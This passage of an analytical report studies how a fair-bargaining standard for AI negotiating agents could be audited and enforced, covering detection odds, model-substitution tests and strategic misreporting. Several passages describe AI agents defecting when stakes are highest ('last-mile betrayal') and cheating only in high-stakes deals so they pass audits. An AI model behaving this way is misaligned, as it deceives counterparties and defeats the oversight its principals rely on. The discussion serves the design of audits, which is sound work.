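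People may behave differently when they hand a negotiation to an agent. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed than in person. It also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat. A developer therefore can't assume that customers will keep a fair default.

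An agent can also depart from the standard without being told to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a gap between specification and execution, in which a principal may commit to fair dealing but the agent decides during the negotiation what that means. It also warns of "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest.

### What it takes to deter a deviation

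Where the standard doesn't enforce itself, signatories can threaten to stop treating a violator as one of them. If a deviation gains g, others detect it with probability p, and detection costs the violator future deals worth L, the threat works when

p × L > g

Suppose a tough agent gains 10 by taking 60 instead of 50, and its developer's customers can expect 40 more deals with signatories. The customers' loss depends on what happens to a violator. They might return to ordinary haggling, in which they get 50 on average but some deals fail, or they might get no deals at all.

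| Consequence of detection | Loss per deal | Loss over 40 deals | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling, with 1% of deals failing | 0.5 | 20 | 50% |
| Haggling, with 10% of deals failing | 5 | 200 | 5% |
| No deals | 50 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The threat of going back to haggling is weakest in everyday commerce, where it would hardly hurt at the 1% failure rate in Liang and Xu's study. Refusing to deal at all is a much stronger threat, but it harms the other signatories as much as the violator, and a joint boycott of a competitor is likely to attract a competition authority's attention.

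Large one-off deals are also hard to protect. If one bargain is a hundred times bigger than the rest and cheating on it gains 1,000, a loss of 200 won't deter the violator even if detection is certain. Last-mile betrayal is therefore hard to prevent through reputation. An agent with a perfect record over 40 small deals may have kept to them only because cheating wasn't worthwhile.

The penalty for breaking the standard may fall on people who didn't gain from it. A customer who secretly tells an agent to hold out for 60 instead of 50 keeps the extra 10, while the developer and all its other customers bear the penalty. The developer would have to restrict what customers can tell the agent, or pass the penalty on to those who give such instructions.

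### Why occasional cheating is hard to catch

The probability of detection depends on how an auditor handles ambiguous cases. Suppose the auditor's test wrongly flags 2% of honest deals and correctly flags 20% of dishonest ones. If a single flag triggered a penalty, an honest agent would have a 64% chance of being penalized within 50 deals. Requiring at least five flags in 50 deals would protect nearly all honest agents, but it would also let most agents that cheat only occasionally escape a penalty.

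| Agent's behaviour over 50 deals | Gain from cheating | Chance of at least five flags | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0.3% | None |
| Cheats in every deal | 500 | 98% | About 510 |
| Cheats in one deal in ten | 50 | 4% | About 1,200 |

A signatory that cheats occasionally gains a tenth as much as one that cheats constantly, but deterring it takes more than twice the penalty. Auditors could detect cheating more reliably by examining more deals or finding a more accurate test.

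Signatories can't rely on victims to complain. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did, yet employees didn't seem to notice such disadvantages. Someone who accepts 40 instead of 50 may likewise never suspect anything went wrong.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor can't look up a rule that a trained agent holds only implicitly, so the obvious approach is to test the agent's behaviour. The instrument problem would be a good test because each of the four rules gives a different answer, whereas three of them give the same answer for an ordinary sale between companies. The auditor should also test the agent in both roles, since a mismatch may show up in only one of them.

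If an agent departs from the rule at random in 1% of cases, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one departure. But an agent that cheats only when the stakes are high might pass any number of low-stakes tests. The results also apply only to the version tested, so a certificate would have to expire when the developer updates the model.

Transaction logs show what agents did in real deals. If both sides use separate code like Cognizant's arbiter, an auditor can put the recorded limits into the formula and check the price. This makes a formula in code much easier to audit than a habit in a model, although the check does not show whether the recorded limits were true. The log also has to include failed negotiations, because an agent that insists on 60 may be easiest to detect from the deals it failed to close.

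#### Is it the same model?

A developer could have one model certified and then use another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting such a switch as a statistical problem in which an auditor compares a service's answers with samples from the advertised model. The suspected substitute there might be a smaller model from the same family, while in bargaining it could be one that negotiates harder.

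Substitution is hardest to notice when the developer substitutes models only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the text a service returns. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, so the test first adjusts for those differences. It then counts the responses that still look unusual and compares the count with what legitimate settings produce. The paper tries the test on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that ran one of two open models. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote one response in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

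A detection rate of 69% would be enough to deter a violator in every row of the table of consequences above, but the test can reveal only that a different model is writing some of the responses. A developer could instead make the certified model tougher just by changing its instructions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also gives reason to be sceptical of relying on outputs alone, because similar models can behave in much the same way. Many stronger methods need access that hosted services don't give. The paper proposes examining the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide.

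#### Checks on hardware and staff

Research on arms-control-style agreements suggests more intrusive checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for states to check which models, data and code their rivals use:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps could intercept the data that passes between chips.
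- Sensors could measure quantities such as power use, to check that declared activities account for all the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Interviews could expose inconsistencies in what staff say.
- Intelligence agencies could gather evidence of their own.

Hardware checks could help a bargaining standard by proving that a developer is using the model the auditor tested. They would not show that the model divides gains correctly, so the auditor would still need the behavioural tests. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a developer can change how an agent bargains with one sentence of instructions, which would barely change the amount of computing power recorded. The hardware checks would therefore have to cover the instructions as well as the model.

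Baker and colleagues think rivals could probably evade the hardware checks until the technology improves, while the checks that rely on staff need relatively little preparation. Whistleblowers seem well suited to a bargaining standard, because deliberately making an agent bargain harder requires somebody to write the instruction or training data. But they can't report a change that nobody intended, such as one that emerges from a new training run.

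Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspections of data centres can often make up for immature verification technology. Under a bargaining standard, inspectors from a neutral body could run the test bargains at the developer's own site and compare the agent's instructions with those the developer filed.

| Method | What it can establish about bargaining | What it can miss |
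|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | How the tested version divides gains in the tested cases | Cheating that starts only at high stakes |
| Transaction logs | Whether recorded deals follow the formula | False inputs and unrecorded talks |
| Text-based identity tests | Whether another model writes some responses | New instructions to the same model |
| Hardware checks | Which model and code ran | Whether the model follows the rule |
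| Whistleblowers, interviews and inspections | Whether staff made the agent tougher | Changes that nobody intended |

In ordinary trade, companies would lose little if the standard failed, so they would probably pay for no more than logs and occasional tests. Disputes that could end in disaster justify inspections and hardware checks. The developers would have to complete these before a dispute began, because they might have no later chance to punish a violator by refusing deals.

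## False preferences and threats under a fixed rule

A signatory can apply the agreed rule faithfully and still gain by controlling the numbers that go into it. If a company misstates what a deal is worth to it, or what it would get without a deal, an auditor who recalculates the Nash solution from the transaction log will find nothing wrong.

A company can gain by exaggerating its utilities if the rule is utilitarian, or by understating them if it is egalitarian. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are unaffected by such changes of scale, but they give a risk-averse company worse terms, so a company can gain by hiding its risk aversion.

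### Pretending not to mind risk

Suppose two parties split 100. The first party's utility equals its share. The second party is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its share, y. If both report truthfully, Nash's rule maximises

(100 − y) × √y

A small increase in y shrinks the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(100 − y) and raises the second at a proportional rate of 1/(2y). The product is largest when these rates are equal, so 2y = 100 − y and the second party gets 33.3.

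The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction, t, of their maximum utilities, which are 100 and 10. The first party's share is then 100t and the second party's is 100t². The shares add up to 100, so t + t² = 1, which makes t about 0.618 and the second party's share about 38.2.

If the second party instead reports that its utility equals its share, the problem looks symmetric and both rules give each party 50. By lying, the second party gains 16.7 under Nash's rule and 11.8 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the first party loses the same amount.

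Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied what happens when both parties choose their reports strategically. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, explains that Crawford and Varian considered a single divisible good and allowed only concave reports, so a party can claim to dislike risk or not to mind it, but not to enjoy it. Under Nash's rule, each party does best by reporting that it doesn't mind risk, whatever the other party reports, so they split the good equally.

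With those reports, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also splits the good equally, so the choice between the two rules no longer matters. A standard could produce the same result by treating every party as indifferent to risk, without asking about their preferences. That would remove the advantage of lying, but it would also ignore real differences in how the parties feel about risk.

Gómez sees no reason why a party willing to lie should stop at claiming indifference to risk. When he allows parties to claim that they enjoy risk, many outcomes become possible. In the example above, the second party could end up with anything from 25 to 50.

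The party that commits to its report first can choose among these outcomes. Nash's rule guarantees each party at least half of its maximum reported utility, so the first party could report a utility function that reaches half its maximum only at a share of 75. The second party can accept 25 or submit an incompatible report, and in Gómez's model a coin toss then decides who gets the whole 100. The coin toss gives the second party an average utility of 5, the same as a guaranteed share of 25, so it gains nothing by resisting. A standard should therefore restrict the reports that agents can make and require them to report at the same time.

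### Lying about several goods

When there are several goods, parties can also lie about which ones they want. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) let two parties report any concave, increasing utility functions over any number of goods and propose how to break ties. He showed that, for a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai–Smorodinsky's, strategic reporting can lead to the same outcome as a market in which both parties have equal budgets.

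Suppose Alder and Birch share 100 hours on the instrument and 100 hours of a technician's time. In an imaginary market, an instrument hour costs 5 tokens, a technician hour costs 3, and each company has 400 tokens. Alder would buy 60 instrument hours and 33.3 technician hours, and Birch would buy the rest.

In Sobel's equilibrium, both companies report that they value the hours at exactly these prices. The Pareto frontier is then a straight line, and both rules give each company hours worth 400 tokens. Many divisions of the hours would give each company that much, so the companies use the tie-breaking stage to pick the one they would have reached in the market. Neither can do better by changing its report, because the other's report limits it to hours worth 400 tokens.

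Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends this result to parties that bring their own goods to the bargain. It holds for every rule that is Pareto-optimal and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. With more than two parties, he also assumes that each prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them. In any equilibrium where the parties report a fixed value per unit of each good, they get a market outcome based on their true preferences, whichever of these rules is used. Developers could therefore spend years arguing over which rule to adopt when their customers' false reports would make the choice irrelevant.

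The result has limits. Sobel also found equilibria with other kinds of reports, and Kıbrıs warns that false reports can lead to wasteful outcomes. When the parties jointly pay for something they all use, even two parties reporting fixed values may reach an outcome both would like to change. For private goods, Kıbrıs suggests a planner could allow only reports with fixed values per unit. Companies would still have to find the right prices, which depend on the preferences they are hiding from each other.

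### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

An agent can also lie about the work it has to do. Rosenschein and Zlotkin study this in *Consenting Agents* with the example of two postmen, who tell each other which letters they have and then divide the deliveries to maximise the product of their savings.

Suppose each postman would have to travel a distance of 8 to deliver his own letters, and one trip of 8 around a loop would deliver everything. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, so each travels 4 on average. Now suppose the first postman hides a letter that he could deliver with a trip of 2. His other letter would take him only 6 to deliver, so he can refuse any deal that sends him around the loop of 8. The second postman then has to deliver all the declared letters, and the first travels only 2 to deliver the hidden one.

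A postman can also invent a letter. Suppose two postmen both have letters for the same two addresses, one near the post office and one farther away in another direction. The first postman claims to have another letter for a place well beyond the near address. The second won't agree to go that far, so the first gets the near address and skips the imaginary delivery.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove some of these opportunities by changing the kind of deal the agents can make. In an *all-or-nothing deal*, a weighted coin decides which agent does everything. If the first postman hides his nearby letter, he appears to save 6 − 8p, where p is his chance of making the trip, and the second postman saves 8p. The product of these savings is largest when p is 3/8. The first postman then travels 8 with probability 3/8 and 2 otherwise, an average of 4.25, compared with 4 if he had told the truth. Inventing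 a letter in the other example also leaves him worse off, because it raises his chance of having to deliver everything from one-half to three-quarters.

A *decoy* is harder to deter. It is a false task that the agent can make real if necessary, for instance by quickly writing a letter to "Dear Resident". A penalty for failing to produce a declared letter doesn't work against an agent that can always produce one.

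Whether these lies pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Rosenschein and Zlotkin distinguish three classes of domain, each of which is a special case of the one before it:

- In a *subadditive* domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen's deliveries are an example.
- In a *concave* domain, extra tasks never add more to the cost of a long list than to the cost of a shorter list contained in it. An example is two agents that pay for database queries and can share the results.
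- In a *modular* domain, combining two sets saves exactly the cost of the tasks they share. An example is sending faxes when the only cost is connecting to each destination.

| Domain | Type of deal | Hiding a task | Inventing a task | Using a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Fixed division of tasks | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays if the penalty is high enough | Can pay |
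| Subadditive | Any lottery over divisions | Can pay | Never pays if the penalty is high enough | Can pay |
| Concave | Fixed division of tasks | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Any lottery over divisions | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Fixed division of tasks | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
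| Modular | Any lottery over divisions | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

All-or-nothing deals therefore make honesty the best strategy in every concave domain, including the modular ones. They don't add to the total cost either, because one agent doing everything never costs more than dividing the work. But one agent must be able to do all the work, and both must be willing to gamble on who does it. A standard could use these deals when agents pool routine queries, but they would be much less suitable for a large project with a deadline.

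Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, find that in subadditive domains, a liar can often profit from a decoy without full information about the other agent's tasks. Their results assume that agents never get in each other's way. They found lying harder to prevent where one agent's actions can interfere with another's goals.

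### Moving the disagreement point

Honest reports about the possible deals still leave the disagreement point open to manipulation. On the instrument, where u1/100 + u2/50 = 1 and Alder can gain at most 60, Nash's rule gives (50, 25) if both companies get nothing without a deal. Suppose Alder persuades the standard's software that it would get 20 without a deal. Nash's rule then maximises

(u1 − 20) × (50 − u1/2)

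The product is largest at u1 = 60, so the solution moves to (60, 20). More generally, if Alder and Birch would get d1 and d2 without a deal, Nash's rule gives Alder 50 + d1/2 − d2, as long as that doesn't exceed the cap. Alder can therefore gain as much by reducing Birch's fallback by 10 as by raising its own by 20.

| Rule | Both fallbacks at 0 | Alder's fallback raised to 20 | Birch's fallback lowered to −10 |
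|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 25) | (60, 20) | (60, 20) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (37.5, 31.25) | (46.7, 26.7) | (40, 30) |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | (46.7, 26.7) | (40, 30) |
| Utilitarian | (60, 20) | (60, 20) | (60, 20) |

Only the utilitarian rule is unaffected by these changes, although a party with a good enough alternative could still refuse the deal. Under the other rules, Alder might be able to gain without lying, by arranging access to a second instrument that it never intends to use. If this raised its fallback to 20, Nash's rule would give it 10 more from the shared instrument, so Alder would come out ahead if the arrangement cost less than 10. That money would be wasted, because the companies would still share the first instrument.

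### Why preparing to do harm can pay

In Nash's 1953 theory, each of two parties first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if they don't agree. The rule then uses the outcome of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point and picks an agreement that both parties prefer to that outcome.

Suppose Alder and Birch can earn 100 together and are able to pay each other. Nash's rule gives Alder

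(100 + d1 − d2) / 2

and gives Birch the rest. Alder therefore wants a threat that makes d1 − d2 as large as possible, and Birch wants one that makes it as small as possible. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a worked example, Egwald Web Services uses such a game to find the best threats for a couple choosing between the theatre and a ball game.

Suppose Alder prepares to cut off Birch's access to some data if the talks fail, which would lower Birch's payoff by 30 and Alder's by 5. Birch can prepare a retaliation that would lower Alder's payoff by 20 and Birch's by 10. The table shows how they would divide the 100.

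| | Birch prepares nothing | Birch prepares to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Alder prepares nothing | 50 and 50 | 45 and 55 |
| Alder prepares to cut off access | 62.5 and 37.5 | 57.5 and 42.5 |

Whatever the other company does, Alder gets 12.5 more by preparing its threat, and Birch gets 5 more by preparing to retaliate. Both will therefore pay for the ability to do harm, even if they never expect to use it. This also makes failure more expensive, because if the talks break down over a software error, the companies lose 65 on top of the 100 they could have earned.

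Replacing Nash's formula doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* generalises the model by letting every group of players choose a joint threat before a settlement rule determines the outcome, and defines equilibrium threats for any such rule. The ROSE value was an attempt to give threats less influence, but it still has trouble with some of them.

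Software could make this problem worse. People may not carry out a threat that would hurt them too, so the other side can refuse to give in. But a developer can build an agent that carries out its threats automatically, as Nash's theory assumes.

### Protecting the inputs

A standard could rely on facts that both sides can observe instead of private reports. For the instrument, these might include booking records and the published price of renting time elsewhere. For money, the standard could treat everyone as indifferent to risk. But INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out that if two people both want more cake and only the order of their preferences counts, different fallbacks are the only reason for unequal shares. Ignoring how strongly the parties feel would therefore give them more reason to fight over the disagreement point.

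Parties can also change observable facts to their advantage. Cognizant's arbiter caps the buyer's ceiling at the catalogue price, so a seller that expects to use the arbiter has a reason to keep that price high.

Developers could also fix the disagreement point in advance. The standard might define it as what each company would get if both stopped dealing with each other, excluding any harm they had prepared. In the data example, Alder and Birch would each get 50 whatever they threatened, so preparing threats would be pointless. But it is hard to decide what counts as simply stopping. If Alder normally provides the data for free, cutting off access could be a threat or just the end of a favour.

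A fixed disagreement point can also ignore a real alternative. If Birch could get 30 elsewhere, it would have no reason to accept the 25 it gets under Nash's rule. For a similar problem in bargaining among larger groups, Ray and Vohra (2024) suggest treating what a subgroup could get on its own as a minimum that the agreement must respect, without subtracting it before multiplying the gains. If a standard applied this to a single company's alternatives, Alder's alternative worth 20 would leave the (50, 25) split unchanged, because Alder already gets more than that. Birch's alternative worth 30 would still raise its gain to 30. Companies would then have no reason to exaggerate small alternatives, but could still gain by inventing large ones.

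Audits work best when a false report leaves evidence. An auditor can check whether a postman delivered a letter he hadn't declared, or whether a company really had an offer to rent another instrument. It is much harder to check how much an hour is worth to a company, because two honest companies can value the same hour differently. The experiments by Stastny and colleagues didn't test this problem, because the agents had no opportunity to misreport their rewards.

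The standard could instead make honesty the best strategy. In another example from *Consenting Agents*, long-distance carriers bid for a phone call. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, each carrier has a reason to bid above its real minimum. If the lowest bidder receives the second-lowest bid, each carrier does best to bid its real minimum, because a higher bid could lose the call but couldn't raise the price it receives. With real minimums of 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute, the first carrier wins and receives 20 cents. The customer pays 2 cents a minute more than the winner's minimum in return for honest bids.

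Such payments can fail if agents don't do what they promise. Zhang and de Weerdt show that VCG mechanisms, a family of payment rules based on the same idea, stop rewarding honesty when agents can refuse to carry out the agreed outcome, and that honest agents can even lose money. Their remedy makes payments depend on what the agents actually do, so honesty is each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest too. A standard could use this approach for work that both sides can verify, but it would also need a way to collect the payments.

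### What private values rule out

A bargain between one buyer and one seller has no second-lowest bid to set the price. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this limits every negotiating procedure. In their model, a seller owns one item, and each side knows only its own value for it. The values are independent, and both sides are indifferent to risk. Each side's value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.

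Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

- Make honesty the best choice for each side when the other is honest.
- Give each side an expected gain of at least zero, whatever its value.
- Complete every trade in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

The theorem also covers procedures in which the parties don't report their values directly. Any equilibrium of a more complicated negotiation has an equivalent in which the parties report their values honestly to a coordinator, who does what their original strategies would have done.

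Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000. Giving each side the whole gain is one way to remove the incentive to lie. The buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, so neither side can improve its price by lying. But if the buyer's value is $700 and the seller's is $400, the buyer pays $400, the seller receives $700, and somebody else has to provide the other $300. The subsidy averages about $167 over all meetings, including those with no trade. This equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

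Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Consider a procedure in which both sides name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. This is the formula in Cognizant's arbiter, apart from the catalogue price. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite an equilibrium found by Chatterjee and Samuelson in which the parties name these prices:

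- Seller: two-thirds of the seller's value, plus $250.
- Buyer: two-thirds of the buyer's value, plus $83.

If the seller's value is $400 and the buyer's is $700, the seller asks for about $517, the buyer offers about $550, and they trade at about $533. If the buyer's value is only $600, the buyer offers about $483 and the deal fails, although a trade would have created a gain of $200. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. For these values, no unsubsidised procedure that both sides would willingly join produces a larger average gain.

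A standard could avoid reports by fixing the price. At a price of $500, each side says only whether it wants to trade and has no reason to lie. The table compares the results.

| Procedure | Worthwhile trades completed | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint with honest reports | 100% | 100% |
| Midpoint with strategic reports | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of $500 | 50% | 75% |

Strategic reporting does less damage than the number of failed trades suggests, because the trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that the loss need not exceed half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

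A fixed price is less reliable when agents bargain over more than one item. In *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) note that a fixed price makes truthful and efficient trade possible for a single item, provided that efficiency means completing only trades that both sides accept at that price. They show that this is no longer possible with several units or several kinds of goods. A contract for cloud computing and technical support could therefore have this problem even if the standard fixed both prices.

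The theorem doesn't apply to every bargain. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below $500 and the buyer's is above it, they can always trade at $500. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with only a few possible values, where the seller's is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* adds that the result can change if the parties can trade any quantity instead of a single item, or if their private information isn't independent.

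Developers might also escape the limit by training agents to report honestly even when lying would get them a better deal. The midpoint rule would then complete every worthwhile trade. But the agent's customer can still lie to it. In the hotel-package example, a traveller who would pay $1,000 could tell the agent that they would pay at most $940. The arbiter would lower the price from $955 to $925, even though the agent had reported its instructions truthfully. If the seller's minimum had been $950, the same lie would have prevented a deal that benefited both sides.

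## Agents built outside the standard

A developer that never signed the standard can still read the published rule, learn what a signatory's agent will accept, and build an agent that demands exactly that much. Unlike a signatory that cheats, this developer has broken no promise and has no certificate to lose.

Suppose a signatory's agent and an outside agent are dividing a profit of 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The standard gives each side 50, but the outside agent demands 60 and won't accept less. The standard has to specify how the signatory's agent responds, and other developers will take that response into account when they design their own agents.

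### Three responses to a demand for 60

A signatory's agent could yield and take 40. Let x be the share of outside agents in the population, and suppose agents meet at random. Two outside agents get nothing from each other. The average payoffs are then:

- Signatory's agent: 50(1 − x) + 40x = 50 − 10x
- Outside agent: 60(1 − x)

When outside agents are rare, they earn more than signatories' agents, so developers have a reason to build more of them. The averages are equal when 50 − 10x = 60 − 60x, which gives x = 0.2. Outside agents then make up 20% of the population, and both groups average 48.

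The loss of 2 out of 50 can grow much larger, because an agent that always yields would also yield to a demand of 90. If every outside agent demands D, their share of the population settles at (D − 50)/50 and everyone averages 50 − (D − 50)²/50. When D is 90, outside agents make up 80% of the population and the average falls to 18.

Always refusing removes the temptation, because an outside agent then gets nothing from anyone and its developer would do better by adopting the standard. But with each refusal, the signatory's customer also loses the 40 they could have had.

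A signatory's agent could instead refuse an outside agent's demands at random, as it might with a signatory that sells tougher agents. The outside agent gains nothing on average by demanding 60 instead of 50 if the signatory's agent accepts less than 50/60 of the time, or about 83%. If the signatory's agent accepts 82% of the time, it averages 32.8 and the outside agent averages 49.2. The remaining 18 is lost because 18% of talks fail. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this rule in *planecrash*, a long work of fiction, and *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends it to threats in general.

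| Response to the demand | Signatory's agent, per meeting with an outside agent | Outside agent, per meeting with a signatory's agent | Signatory's agent overall, with 20% outside agents | Outside agent overall, with 20% outside agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 40 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Accept 82% of the time | 32.8 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 39.4 |

The overall figures assume that outside agents can't make deals with each other. But an outside agent that recognises signatories' agents, perhaps from a card listing the standards they support, could demand 60 from them and settle for 50 with everyone else. If signatories' agents always gave in, they would average 10 less than outside agents, however common outside agents became.

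Random refusal also becomes less effective as outside agents become more common. If a signatory's agent accepts 82% of demands, it gets on average 17.2 less than an even split when it meets an outside agent, while the outside agent gets only 0.8 less. At that rate, signatories stay ahead only while outside agents make up less than about 4% of the population. With 20% outside agents, signatories would have to accept less than 75% of the time to stay ahead, and with 40%, less than half the time.

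### Setting the odds

The right probability depends on how much the outside agent would lose if the talks failed. Suppose its fair share is F, it demands D, and it gets N without a deal. Demanding D doesn't pay if the signatory's agent accepts with a probability below

(F − N) / (D − N)

Samin applies the same reasoning to a game of Chicken in which the fair payoff is 2. A player who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way and loses 100 if neither does. The formula gives 102/105, so the other player can swerve 97% of the time without rewarding the threat. The other player rarely has to refuse because a crash would be so bad for the player making the threat. The rule requires refusing much more often against an extreme demand for ordinary profit. If an outside agent demands 90 out of 100, a signatory's agent can accept just under 56% of the time and averages less than 6.

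A reader of Samin's post had thought of a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes 50 the best demand, but more deals fail. A signatory's agent would accept an offer of 40 only 40% of the time and an offer of 10 only 10% of the time.

A signatory's agent must accept unfair demands less often if the outside agent has other opportunities. If the outside agent could get 30 elsewhere, a signatory's agent would have to accept a demand for 60 less than two-thirds of the time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, warns that a worse deal does not discourage an agent that can get the same offer again elsewhere. Suppose the outside agent can try a second signatory after a refusal without losing anything. If each signatory accepts 82% of the time, it gets 60 from one of them 97% of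 the time and averages 58. Signatories would have to accept less than 59% of the time or tell each other about refusals. If the outside agent could keep trying without loss, no fixed acceptance probability above zero would be low enough.

An outside agent might also make the same signatory a better offer after a refusal. Another reader imagined an agent that evaluates each offer separately, so its counterpart can start with a terrible offer and improve it slightly after each refusal. Samin pointed out that accepting only a fair split after the first refusal doesn't solve this, because an outside agent could demand 90, get it half the time, and accept 50 otherwise, for an average of 70. He suggests always refusing early offers and randomising only when the other side has reached its final one.

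A signatory's agent that refused to reopen talks would lose some good deals, because a counterpart can have an honest reason to improve its offer. The counterpart might have tried its alternative to a deal and found it worse than expected. The signatory's agent can't always tell whether a better offer reflects new information or is a bargaining tactic.

### Agents that do not adjust

Refusing deals discourages a demand only if someone on the other side responds to the refusals. An outside developer might not respond if it hasn't heard of the standard, has stopped updating its agent, or earns most of its money from deals with agents that yield to the demand.

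Suppose a share s of the agents that an outside agent meets follow the standard and the rest always yield. Demanding 60 then earns the outside agent an average of 49.2s + 60(1 − s), which is more than 50 unless s is above 93%. If signatories made up half the market, they could still deter the demand by accepting it less than two-thirds of the time. If they made up less than a sixth, demanding 60 would average more than 50 even if they always refused. A new standard with few signatories therefore can't discourage such an agent, and its signatories would only lose deals by refusing.

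Samin uses the word "stone" for a player that never adjusts, and recommends responding to it as to any other player, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build stones. One reader objected that a driver would obviously swerve to avoid a boulder. Samin agreed, provided that nobody had sent the boulder to make the driver swerve. That distinction is hard to apply to software, because an old program that demands 60 by accident behaves like one whose developer chose the number to exploit signatories. A signatory's agent that treats both programs like any other player gets 7.2 less per meeting than it would by yielding.

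Even a few agents that never compromise can change how other agents bargain. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargainers who might be obstinate and always insist on a particular share. An ordinary bargainer can profit by imitating an obstinate one, so both sides may hold out, each hoping the other will give in first.

Suppose 1% of agents will never take less than 60, the rest pretend to be like them, and each round of delay shrinks the profit by 1%. An ordinary agent can take 40 now or wait a round in the hope of getting 60. It is indifferent between the two if the other side has about a 2% chance of giving in each round. At that rate, only the truly obstinate agents are still holding out after about 230 rounds. Ordinary agents average 40 each, which is what they would have got by yielding immediately, and the other 20 is lost to delay.

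A published standard could help because signatories' agents would no longer have to pretend to be obstinate. If everyone knows they never take less than 50, an ordinary outside agent has no reason to wait for them to give in. This wouldn't work if signatories' agents accepted 60–40 splits at random, because they couldn't then claim to be obstinate.

### Whose commitment comes first

Another of Samin's readers made the deeper objection that the two sides are in the same position. A signatory's agent wants to ignore the outside agent's commitment so that the outside agent gains nothing by making it. The outside agent has the same reason to ignore the signatory's policy of refusing. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* describes a player who uses the random-refusal formula to hold out for $8, and calls that a threat too.

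An outside agent that considers 60 its fair share could do the same by accepting an even split just under 80% of the time, so that the signatory's agent averaged less than 40. The formula protects whatever split an agent considers fair, so both agents would be following it, and roughly one in five talks would fail whichever of them made the offer.

If agents expect others to give way to existing commitments, each wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the *commitment races problem* in 2019. The danger is that agents commit before they have thought through the consequences. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may commit before either finds out about the other's commitment.

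Samin replies that an agent's decision doesn't have to depend on the order of events. The agent can refuse a demand for 60 just as often whether the other side committed yesterday or ten years ago. If both sides know this, committing early brings no advantage. But an outside developer may have built its agent on the assumption that others would yield, and discovering the mistake later doesn't undo the commitment.

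The standard is an early and fairly visible commitment, so developers that design their agents after its publication can't reasonably expect signatories to accept 40. This is an advantage over letting each agent decide in secret, but it also gives competing standards bodies a reason to publish first.

### Honest agents with another rule

An outside agent may not be trying to exploit anyone. It might follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when the standard prescribes Nash's, or it might honestly think it could get 20 without a deal, in which case Nash's rule would give it 60 of the 100.

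Yudkowsky's 2013 post is mainly about this kind of disagreement. He considers a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One player thinks (12, 12) is fair, while the other thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player accepts (11, 13), others have a reason to invent ideas of fairness that favour them. But the first player can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player then gets less than the 12 it would have got under (12, 12).

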